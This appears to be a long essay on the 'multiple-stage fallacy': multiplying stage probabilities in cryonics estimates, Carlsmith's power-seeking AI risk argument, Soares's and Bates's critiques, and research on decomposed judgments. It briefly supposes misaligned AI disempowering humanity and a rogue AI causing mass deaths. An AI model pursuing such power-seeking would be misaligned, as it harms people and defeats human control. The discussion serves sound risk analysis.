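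He did not accept the objection about omitted routes. He put the chance that someone would revive his body directly, rather than scan his brain and run it as a computer program, at under 0.1%, because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. Other suggestions, such as being copied in another universe, seemed even less likely to him.

Kaufman did admit to one mistake in the first version. He had included so many categories labeled "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a follow-up, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, where he also collected estimates from several other people. Yudkowsky still called the exercise a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He said he could make cryonics look almost certain to succeed by lumping the failures together and dividing the routes to success into many small ones. Kaufman answered that his participants had been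 willing to give near-zero probabilities of failure, and that most of the total risk came from a few questions they took seriously. If so, removing the minor questions would barely have changed the result.

In response to the charge that he was a motivated skeptic, Kaufman said he had wanted cryonics to work. He had also set his threshold before he built the model, so he could not adjust it to fit the result. Setting the threshold first does not keep bias out of the inputs, but it is more than most people who make staged estimates do.

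The format also lets readers correct the estimate for a single stage, an advantage that Kaufman did not mention in his reply but that his original post shows. He first put a 40% chance on a technical failure thawing his body, then cut it to 5% after readers pointed out that the frozen bodies stay cold for a long time even if the cooling stops. This raised the chance of getting past that stage from 60% to 95%, which raised his overall estimate of success by more than half. If he had published only the overall estimate, readers could not have known that he was worried about the refrigeration.

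Kaufman defended the method in general by saying that businesses use it all the time to estimate conversion funnels, the steps by which visitors to a website become customers. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 visitors put something in their basket, and 50 of those 200 pay. The two rates, 20% and 25%, multiply to an overall rate of 5%. He thought such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly, though he gave no figures.

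The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because funnels show only that multiplying works when the inputs are good, which nobody disputed. A shop that already has customers can count how many people reach each step and how many go on, so each rate is automatically conditional on reaching that step, and the shop will soon see any error in its sales figures. This is the "actual sampling" that Yudkowsky had exempted years earlier. A funnel for a product that nobody has sold yet would be a better comparison with cryonics, but even there the forecaster can borrow rates from similar products.

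### The dialogue about a rhetorical trick

Many people who make staged estimates offer Kaufman's first defense, that their probabilities are conditional. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Hero Licensing* that this may change very little. The work is an imaginary dialogue set in 2010, when he was starting to write a Harry Potter story that later became extremely popular. His younger self gives success on that scale about a 10% chance. A skeptic named Pat breaks this into factors, assigning 80% to his staying enthusiastic, 50% to his writing fast enough, 25% to his getting the story he imagines onto the page, and 50% to his learning quickly. The product is 5%, before Pat considers how readers will react.

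The younger Yudkowsky objects that the factors depend on one another, and Pat offers to ask for conditional probabilities instead. Yudkowsky replies that Pat would have come up with the same numbers anyway, by picking something low that sounds reasonable. He calls the procedure "just a rhetorical trick" and says he has never seen an informal breakdown of this kind whose conclusion required every premise.

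The point about rewording is good, and it applies to anyone who thinks that adding "given that the earlier stages happened" to each question is enough. But the dialogue has the same weakness as the Trump example as evidence about the method, because Yudkowsky wrote it knowing that the story had succeeded. It also doesn't clearly show that stages lower estimates. Pat had said that a reasonable probability was about 0.1% before listing any factors, and the staged estimate, though incomplete, was fifty times higher.

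### Whether "fallacy" is the right word

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the mistakes that Yudkowsky lists. The commenter thought the name encouraged people to confuse the two. Yudkowsky had pointed to a particular mistake by Silver, but had asserted that Kaufman made the mistakes without showing where. Other readers agreed that the label makes this easy to do. One of them went through Kaufman's post and found that its biggest problem was that the "other" categories were too large. Kaufman replied that he had already reduced them.

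Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, joked that there is also a "fallacy" of thinking the chain rule is false. He thinks the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition each stage's probability properly on the earlier stages. He also thinks too many people have picked up the name "multiple-stage fallacy" without reading the explanation.

In logic, a formal fallacy is an argument whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, and multiplying conditional probabilities is not one. Arbital uses the word more loosely, to mean a way of thinking that people should avoid. By that standard the label could be justified if people who reason in stages nearly always go wrong, but showing this requires looking at their estimates. Arbital words the charge cautiously, referring to the "purported" fallacy and its "alleged" problem.

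The dispute over the AI estimate of 2.6% went much like the one over cryonics. The reviewer knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the others. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who gets through the first three stages will very likely get through the rest, while misaligned AI is far from guaranteed to kill everyone. Harms replied that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages is not enough. The reviewer had based his numbers partly on an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general allowance for uncertainty, and Harms thought this made no sense once he was imagining specific worlds in which several things had already happened.

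Harms gave an example in which humanity must survive superintelligence in every year of the next century. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, and do the same for every other year. Multiplying those chances puts the risk of extinction at 63%. An author can therefore raise the estimate by listing requirements for survival, just as an author can lower it by listing requirements for catastrophe.

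The remaining charge is that when people supply stage probabilities from judgment alone, their errors lean mostly one way, so the product is usually too low for whatever outcome the stages lead to. If the errors were as likely to be too high as too low, a small product would give a critic no particular reason for suspicion. Yudkowsky's 2016 examples cannot settle this. One is a single election, and the other concerns cryonics, where nobody will know for decades, if ever, whether Kaufman's estimate was too low. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's argument are closer to a proper comparison, but when a forecaster's product and overall estimate differ, we cannot tell which is wrong because there is no outcome to check them against.

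## Dependence between stages and uncertainty about the inputs

People who multiply stage probabilities will tend to underestimate the risk if they overlook a factor that affects several stages at once, even if their figure for each stage is reasonable on its own. Each early stage that happens is evidence about that factor, so the later conditional probabilities should often be far higher than they first seem.

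### A hidden common cause

Suppose a catastrophe needs six stages. In half of possible worlds, conditions favor it and each stage has a probability of 0.9. In the other half, each stage has a probability of 0.2. Within either kind of world, the stages are independent. Nobody knows which kind of world they live in, so each stage on its own has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. An author who multiplies the six stage probabilities of 0.55 together gets just under 3%.

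All six stages happen with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, in the favorable half of worlds, and with probability 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%, in the other half. The true probability is the average of the two, about 27%, which is nearly ten times the author's figure.

Counting worlds shows where the estimate went wrong. Of 1,000 worlds, 500 are favorable. The first stage leaves 450 of these and 100 of the other 500, so 82% of the remaining 550 worlds are favorable, up from 50% at the start. At the second stage, 405 of the 450 favorable worlds and 20 of the 100 others pass, so the correct conditional probability is 425/550, or 0.77. The later stages follow the same pattern.

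| Stage | Probability given the earlier stages | Running product | Share of surviving worlds that are favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 55% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 43% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 37% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 33% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 27% | over 99.9% |

The conditional probabilities level off at 0.90 because even in a favorable world each stage fails one time in ten. An author who adjusts only partway, raising all five later figures from 0.55 to 0.70, still gets 9%, a third of the right answer.

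The size of the error depends on how much the two kinds of world differ. If the stage probabilities were 0.65 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, each stage would still average 0.55, but the true answer would be only about 4%. So the existence of a common cause is not enough to show that an estimate is badly wrong. Engineers face the same question with common-cause failure, where a single event such as a flood disables several safety systems at once.

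### Soares's argument and Carlsmith's reply

Nate Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argues that if one or two surprising stages have already happened, "some underlying force" is probably driving all the stages, so the later ones should look much more likely than before. He thinks Silver's forecast about Trump failed to account for this.

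Soares adds a reason that does not depend on identifying the force. The future usually surprises people, so if the first few stages that somebody listed in advance do happen, the model behind the list probably got something right, and general doubts about it should shrink. A 2023 post on LessWrong compares this to trading. Someone who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer will hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even without knowing what the market got right. According to the post, people find this adjustment especially hard because they have to trust a way of thinking they do not share.

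How much to adjust depends on how much the stage's probability differs between the rival theories. In the example, the first stage was 4.5 times as likely in a favorable world as in an unfavorable one, so passing it was evidence of a favorable world. If its probability had been 0.8 in both, passing it would not have been evidence for either. Carlsmith's first two premises are closer to this second case. Many people who expect AI to turn out well also expect powerful AI to arrive and companies to want it, so the truth of those premises would be little evidence for pessimism.

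The size of any update is also limited. A and B cannot both be true more often than B is, so P(B|A) can never exceed P(B)/P(A). Carlsmith gave his first premise 65%, so learning that it was true could multiply the probability of another claim by at most about 1.54. His first four premises together had a probability of only about 14%, so learning that all four were true could multiply another claim's probability by at most about seven. The update Soares argues for could therefore be largest at the fifth premise, that a trillion-dollar disaster grows into permanent disempowerment.

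Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he expected the two to be linked. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising his fifth premise to reflect a stronger correlation between them.

Carlsmith answered the general objection by saying that a forecaster who suspects an underlying force should make it a premise. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is an unusually effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate how likely that is, and also count the cases in which he wins without being one. This works in the six-stage example. The new premise is that conditions are favorable, which has a probability of 0.5. If they are, each of the six stages has a probability of 0.9. The product is 27%, and the cases in which conditions are unfavorable add only about 0.003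 percentage points.

Carlsmith also pointed out that some arguments do depend on several unrelated things, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. For AI, he thought that how easy alignment is seemed largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well society responds. He could think of a few possible common causes, including a sudden jump in AI capability, a generally incompetent civilization, and "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning that Yudkowsky's whole picture of AI is correct.

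That last candidate matters because stages can be dependent in a person's credences without any physical connection between them. Suppose someone has a 20% credence in Yudkowsky's picture. If it is right, alignment is very hard and society fails to regain control, each with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, each has a probability of 0.3. Each claim then has an overall probability of 0.43. But learning that alignment is very hard raises the person's credence in Yudkowsky's picture from 20% to 44%, which raises the probability that society fails to regain control from 0.43 to 0.59. Carlsmith is right that the difficulty of alignment does not cause society to respond badly, but this does not justify treating the two as independent in an estimate.

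The date when artificial general intelligence arrives may also matter more than he allowed. According to a summary of Soares's replies, he would give humanity much better odds if it came after 2070. Even if the date doesn't change how hard alignment is, it surely affects whether people solve it in time.

### Correlations in the reviewers' answers

The LessWrong post also looked for evidence of dependence in the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave. Its author converted these to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 1, and calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of premises. More of the correlations were positive than the author would have expected by chance.

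Some of the pairs had plausible explanations. Reviewers who thought safe systems would be much harder to build also tended to expect that power-seeking would grow into a takeover. The author suggested that a belief in sudden jumps in AI capability might explain both answers. Answers about incentives to build APS systems also tended to correlate with answers about trillion-dollar damage, perhaps because some reviewers generally expect strong incentives to outweigh caution.

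The author warned readers to put almost no trust in the significance test. It treated the correlations as independent, which they are not, since the same few people supplied all the answers. The sample is also tiny. With twelve people, a correlation must be about 0.58 or higher to pass the usual 5% test, and six premises produce 15 pairs, so roughly one would pass by chance alone. The calculation left out one anonymous reviewer, and to include Soares, the author had to divide his merged estimates among the premises.

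Even with better data, a pattern across people would not show that any reviewer conditioned badly. The reviewers were already giving conditional probabilities, and a consistent pessimist and a consistent optimist could each have conditioned correctly. The pattern matters to a reader who does not know which of them to believe. For that reader, whether the pessimists are right is a hidden factor like the one in the six-stage example, so multiplying the average probabilities for each premise would give too low a result.

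### Dependence that lowers the product

An early stage can also make a later one less likely. Suppose an AI disaster has a probability of 0.5, and governments fail to impose strict controls with probability 0.3 if the disaster happens and 0.7 if it does not. The overall probability of failure is 0.5, so an author who ignores the dependence will multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 0.25. The correct probability of a disaster followed by failure is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

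Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about this kind of effect. Soares argued that the coronavirus was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet he did not expect governments to stop even the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but again pointed to the reaction to nuclear accidents, which were much smaller disasters. He also imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before a desperate effort, such as shutting down the internet, brings it under control. He could readily see countries then threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters.

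So the same two premises may be linked in opposite ways. An AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be able to do worse, but a society that has suffered such damage is more likely to fight back. Soares accepted that Carlsmith's scenario might change attitudes, but doubted that an AI would be powerful enough to do that much damage and too weak to disempower humanity. Saying only that the stages are "correlated" does not settle which effect is larger.

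The greater risk of war that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected in a world on course for transformative AI is another negative link.

### When the inputs themselves are uncertain

Authors are rarely sure of their stage probabilities, and many give a range. The effect of this uncertainty on the product depends on whether the inputs vary together.

Suppose the right probability for each of two stages is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, so the mean for each is 0.5. If the two inputs are independent, the four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The mean of these products is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5. The mean of a product of independent inputs always equals the product of their means, so multiplying the mean for each stage gives the right overall probability however uncertain the inputs are.

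If the inputs are positively correlated, the mean product is higher. In the extreme case both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, so the product is 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. If one is high exactly when the other is low, the product is always 0.09. For two inputs X and Y the general formula is

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y),

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

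The median, by contrast, is 0.09 in the independent case, about a third of the mean, because one large value raises the mean without changing the median. The relative gap widens as an author adds stages. With six independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean product is about 1.6% and the median is about 0.07%. The product is below the mean nearly nine times in ten. A single low input makes the product low, and high inputs cannot offset it because a probability cannot exceed 1.

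Carlsmith's low, central and high sets of inputs gave about 1%, 5% and 40%, which shows how much this could matter. Weighting them a quarter, a half and a quarter gives a mean of about 13%. These weights are illustrative, and all six premises would be at the high end together only if something linked them. But an author who believes in such a link and reports 5% is giving the middle of the range instead of the overall probability, which is the mean.

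### The 1.6% estimate in "Dissolving" AI Risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, centers on the gap between mean and median and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. It was one of six winners among 135 entries and received a third prize of $25,000, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

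Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, all conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence. The average answers ranged from 57%, for an AI growing powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six averages is 18.7%.

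Bates thought this figure concealed the uncertainty, so he ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he picked a random survey answer to each of the six questions, usually from six different people, and multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that "means are misleading".

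The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of simulations, and converts the result back into a probability. Very low values pull this mean down strongly. For 1% and 50%, it is about 9%, whereas the ordinary mean is 25.5%.

Picking each answer from a different person also removes any connection between the answers. If half the respondents to a survey answer 0.9 to all six questions and the other half answer 0.2, multiplying each person's own answers gives an average of 27%, as in the hidden-factor example. Shuffling the answers among respondents before multiplying lowers the average to 3%. Bates conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and later gave readers figures that show the effect in his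 own survey.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The shuffled mean of 9.7% is almost exactly the product of the six ordinary mean answers, as expected from the rule for independent inputs. The respondents' own products average nearly twice as much, so people who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to others. But the choice of average matters much more than the shuffling, and lowers the result by a factor of six or more in both rows.

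In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, the researcher Jaime Sevilla called the independence assumption the core problem. He defended the geometric mean of odds and would have used it to combine the respondents' overall probabilities. Multiplying each respondent's own stage probabilities and combining the products this way gives 2.3%, still below 3%, so the independence assumption cannot be the main reason the headline estimate was so low.

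Bates also asked respondents for the overall risk in a single question. The geometric mean of odds for those answers was 23.2%, ten times the figure for the products of the same people's stage probabilities. He considered the survey consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but 18.7% is a product of group averages, so it cannot show whether individuals were consistent. Some respondents may have answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier stages had occurred. A few extreme answers also had a large influence. When Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

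### Which summary a decision-maker should use

Bates took his method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations although estimates suggest there should be many. He explains their point with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilizations or none, the mean is five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

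Ted Sanders, co-author of the ten-step estimate for 2043, objected in the comments on Schukraft's announcement that this does not carry over to AI risk. The expected number of civilizations and the probability that there are none are different quantities, so both can be high. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not. If a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 18%.

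Bates's own results support the same point. He described the simulations as worlds we might live in. If 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is more than 1.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought the headline should have been the mean of 9.7%. That is right if we accept the simulated worlds, but the shuffling is a good reason not to.

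An official who can prevent a $100 million disaster for $10 million might think its risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%. The mean risk is 20.5%, so prevention is worth paying for. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 7.6%, which would lead the official to refuse. Over 1,000 such decisions, refusing would lead to about 205 disasters costing $20.5 billion, while prevention would have cost $10 billion. The median can mislead even more, because it would stay the same if disaster became certain in the worst worlds.

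Sevilla defends the geometric mean for a different task, combining the opinions of several forecasters. He says it has performed best in tests of methods for combining forecasts of complex events. He also points out that with an ordinary mean, one alarmed expert among ten can keep the group's figure at a tenth of his own or higher. A decision-maker could reasonably use the geometric mean to turn many forecasts into one. But once she has settled on how likely each possible level of risk is, she should take the ordinary mean. If she thinks some of the forecasters are unreliable, she can give them less weight first.

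Bates has a stronger case that the spread of possible risks matters as well as the average. If the official could learn the true risk before paying, he would buy prevention only if the risk was 40%. His expected gain would rise from $10.5 million to $15 million, so the information would be worth up to $4.5 million. Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on learning whether the risk is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

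This advice assumes that the different levels of risk correspond to facts that someone could discover in time, and the survey cannot show that they do. One respondent may answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on chance and no research could predict it. Another may answer 50% because she is torn between 1% and 99% and expects further research to show which is right. Their answers are identical in Bates's data, but only the second respondent has a reason to pay for the research.

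## How the number of stages affects the answer

The probability of a catastrophe does not depend on how many stages an author splits it into. If an author divides a stage with a probability of 0.64 into two equally likely steps, each step should get 0.8, so the product is still 0.64. Smaller steps need higher probabilities, but critics say that people prefer middling numbers and do not raise their estimates enough. This is the third error Yudkowsky described.

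Suppose a forecaster never gives any claim about the future a probability above 90%. However strong her evidence for each stage, her final estimate can be at most 73% with three stages, 53% with six, 28% with twelve, and 8% with twenty-four.

| Stages | Highest total if no stage exceeds 0.9 | Total if every stage gets 0.5 | Probability each stage needs for a total of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% | 79% |
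| 6 | 53% | 1.6% | 89% |
| 12 | 28% | 0.02% | 94% |
| 24 | 8% | 0.000006% | 97% |

The cap distorts the answer only when the stages are nearly certain, because an honest forecaster would stay below 0.9 on doubtful stages anyway. A reader who is unwilling to go above 0.8 on any of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps can get a final probability of at most about 11%, whatever she knows about AI.

The same reluctance can inflate an estimate when a forecaster lists several routes to an outcome, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If the forecaster never assigns a probability below 0.1, the probabilities of ten mutually exclusive routes add up to at least 1.

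### One in 2ⁿ

In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the product of their estimates drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for Soares's three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

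Carlsmith's figures do not follow the rule closely. The rule implies that his three-premise version would give eight times the answer of his six-premise version, but the two answers were nearly the same. The typical premise got about 36% in the short version and 61% in the long one, so he did give smaller steps higher probabilities, though he already knew the long version's answer when he set the probabilities for the short one.

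Soares also tried the exercise himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He guessed that six premises would bring him lower, then chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he had not fully allowed for the effect. But he was choosing numbers off the cuff, to the nearest five points. Raising each of the four figures below 100% by two and a half points would bring the product back to about 77%, so rounding could explain the drop.

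Carlsmith replied that the argument could hardly have fewer than three premises: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He thought reasonable people could be unsure of each one separately, and that nobody could fairly claim so short a list had been lengthened to lower the final probability.

Another critic made the point with a calculation. Suppose an estimator has a 90% chance of not setting the first probability too low, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the five later ones, which are harder to judge. The chance that none of the six is too low is only 8%, and the critic concluded that a staged estimate has at least a 90% chance of being severely too low. This does not follow, because one stage can be too low while another is too high, and the product can still come out right or even too high. If the estimator were just as likely to set each stage too high,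 the product would almost certainly be an overestimate by the same calculation.

### Whether people avoid extreme probabilities

Some of the best-known experiments on confidence found that people give extreme probabilities far too readily. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. In a second experiment, 40 people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. They still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and 83% of those answers were correct.

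Multiplying overconfident judgments can give a result that is much too high. If someone is 99% confident in each of six answers, multiplying those confidences gives 94%. But if each answer has only a 73% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 15%.

These people were judging facts they thought they knew, and few of them had read about overconfidence. Someone estimating a late stage of an AI catastrophe has less to go on and may know that literature well. Research on how people behave when they know little is more relevant to her. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for each event listed. They called this partition dependence and suggested that a typical person starts with equal shares, then adjusts too little for what she knows.

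*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment of this type, explains how the wording of a question can change the probability people start from. People who are asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may think of two possibilities, that it will or won't, and start near one half. People who are asked which day will be hottest may compare seven days and start near one seventh.

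If people do start this way, Soares's rule is what we should expect from a forecaster with no information. She gives each yes-or-no stage a probability of one half, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. If she divided 100% equally among seven outcomes, the catastrophe and a first failure at each of the six stages, she would give the catastrophe 14%. If asked only whether the catastrophe will happen, she would answer 50%, although she has no information in any of the three cases.

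A forecaster who knows something about the question will be pulled only part of the way toward 50%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief independent of that support. Suppose a forecaster's answer to any yes-or-no question is always a fifth of the way from the correct probability to 50%. The table compares the product of her answers about six stages with her answer to a single question about the whole outcome.

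| Correct probability of each stage | Correct total | Product of her six answers | Her one-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 8% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.15% | 10% |

The product is too low when the stages are likely and too high when they are unlikely. The one-step answer is also wrong, and its error is much larger for improbable outcomes. When the correct stage probability is 0.7, the product is too low and the one-step answer is too high, so a forecaster who noticed the gap would be wrong to trust either. The example shows that a preference for middling numbers does not by itself make staged estimates too low, although real people are less mechanical and sometimes give probabilities below 10%.

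### Errors in judging the whole outcome at once

Multiplying stage probabilities could improve an estimate if people overrate outcomes that require several things to happen. Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 experiments on compound events suggest that they do. Given a choice of bets, many people preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time (a 48% chance of winning), to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). People also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). They seem to have started from the chance of a single draw and adjusted too little for the repetition.

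The stakes in these choices were small, since the bets differed by only two points. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a larger effect among 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, and they published the result the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the geometric mean of its estimates was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to imagine.

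A detailed story about an AI takeover could have the same effect on a reader who judges it as a whole. Asking her for the probability of each stage makes her consider separately whether the early events will happen. This helps only if she then multiplies the probabilities, because a list of stages is also a detailed story.

Direct estimates of rare outcomes can be far too high. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, college students and members of the League of Women Voters were told how many Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They put botulism at 183 deaths a year when the statistical figure was 2, and tornadoes at 564 when it was 99. They underestimated common causes, putting diabetes at 1,476 deaths when the figure was almost 39,000. If an existential catastrophe is rare, a direct guess at its probability could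 be too high by a large factor.

Plans are a more familiar case. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans later found that people expected a task to take longer after listing its parts. Readers of Kaufman's cryonics estimate defended his long list of possible failures on this ground, since cryonics is a plan that needs many things to go right.

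The implications of the planning results for AI are less clear. The results concern people's optimism about their own projects, and an AI takeover is not a project of the people estimating its probability. This kind of optimism is most likely to affect estimates for the plan to make powerful AI safe in time. Splitting that plan into its parts would lower the estimated chance of success and so raise the estimated risk.

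### What people leave out, and what they unpack

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) provides the most direct evidence that a list changes people's judgment. The study used a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a last branch for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged on each branch. Ninety-three students saw the whole tree, and two smaller groups saw trees without three of the six named branches.

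Students who saw the whole tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and another 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. For the 29 students whose tree lacked those three branches, "other" should therefore have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. For the 26 students whose tree lacked a different set of three branches, it should have been 61% but was 23%. Both groups spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see.

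Experience did not help much when the researchers repeated the study with car mechanics, who had worked for about 15 years on average. Mechanics who saw the shortened tree assigned 22% to "other", while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied it should be 44%. In another study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

The missing branches correspond to routes that a staged estimate omits. An author who adds "one or two points for other routes" may be doing what the students did with "other".

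The same experiments give less support to the idea that detail alone distorts judgment. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some branches, had only small effects, but people thought a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes a general account in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Unpacking an outcome into named parts raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart disease and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

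People may have taken the researchers' choice of categories as a hint about what was common. To rule this out, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digits could not be a hint, and the average estimates for each digit still added up to more than 100%.

Carlsmith's six premises identify six ways humanity could escape catastrophe, since each premise could turn out to be false. A single question about the chance of catastrophe groups them all under "no catastrophe" without listing them. On Tversky and Koehler's account, listing them should lead people to judge escape more likely and catastrophe less likely. This is the strongest psychological reason to expect staged estimates to be lower than one-step estimates.

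This does not show that multi-stage estimates are lower than the truth. If people forget ways to escape when they answer in one step, as the students forgot the ignition system, naming those ways corrects a mistake. In the natural-causes experiment, the true share was above both estimates, so the higher one, from the people who judged the parts separately, was closer.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking a category into examples did not generally raise its judged probability, and that untypical examples lowered it. An author who illustrated the ways to escape with far-fetched examples might therefore make escape seem less likely. Tversky and Koehler themselves found that the judged probabilities of the two opposite answers to a yes-or-no question add up to about 100%. Each stage in a conjunctive decomposition is a yes-or-no question, so the experiments on dividing a total into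 many shares do not directly apply to it.

### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Research on decomposition began with estimates of quantities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group directly estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. The other estimated components of the same quantities, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially on the problems people knew least about.

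Later work found that the benefit of splitting an estimate into parts depends on the size of the quantity. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten problems to 280 people recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper, and randomly assigned each person to estimate directly or in parts. Six problems had answers in the millions or billions, and splitting helped with five of them. Direct estimates of the area of the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 34, compared with 1.7 for estimates built from parts. For world wheat production, the error fell from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7.

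Splitting made estimates worse on three of the four problems with small answers. People who directly guessed how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 47 for people who built up the number from its parts. MacGregor and Armstrong noted that the parts of this problem were no easier to judge than the whole, so splitting only gave people more chances to make mistakes.

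They attributed the benefit for large quantities to people's poor grasp of extreme numbers. For example, the 1975 paper had misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without noticing. They suggested that very small numbers, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, could pose the same problem. That would be a reason to split an improbable event into more likely stages, provided that people can judge the stages better than the event itself.

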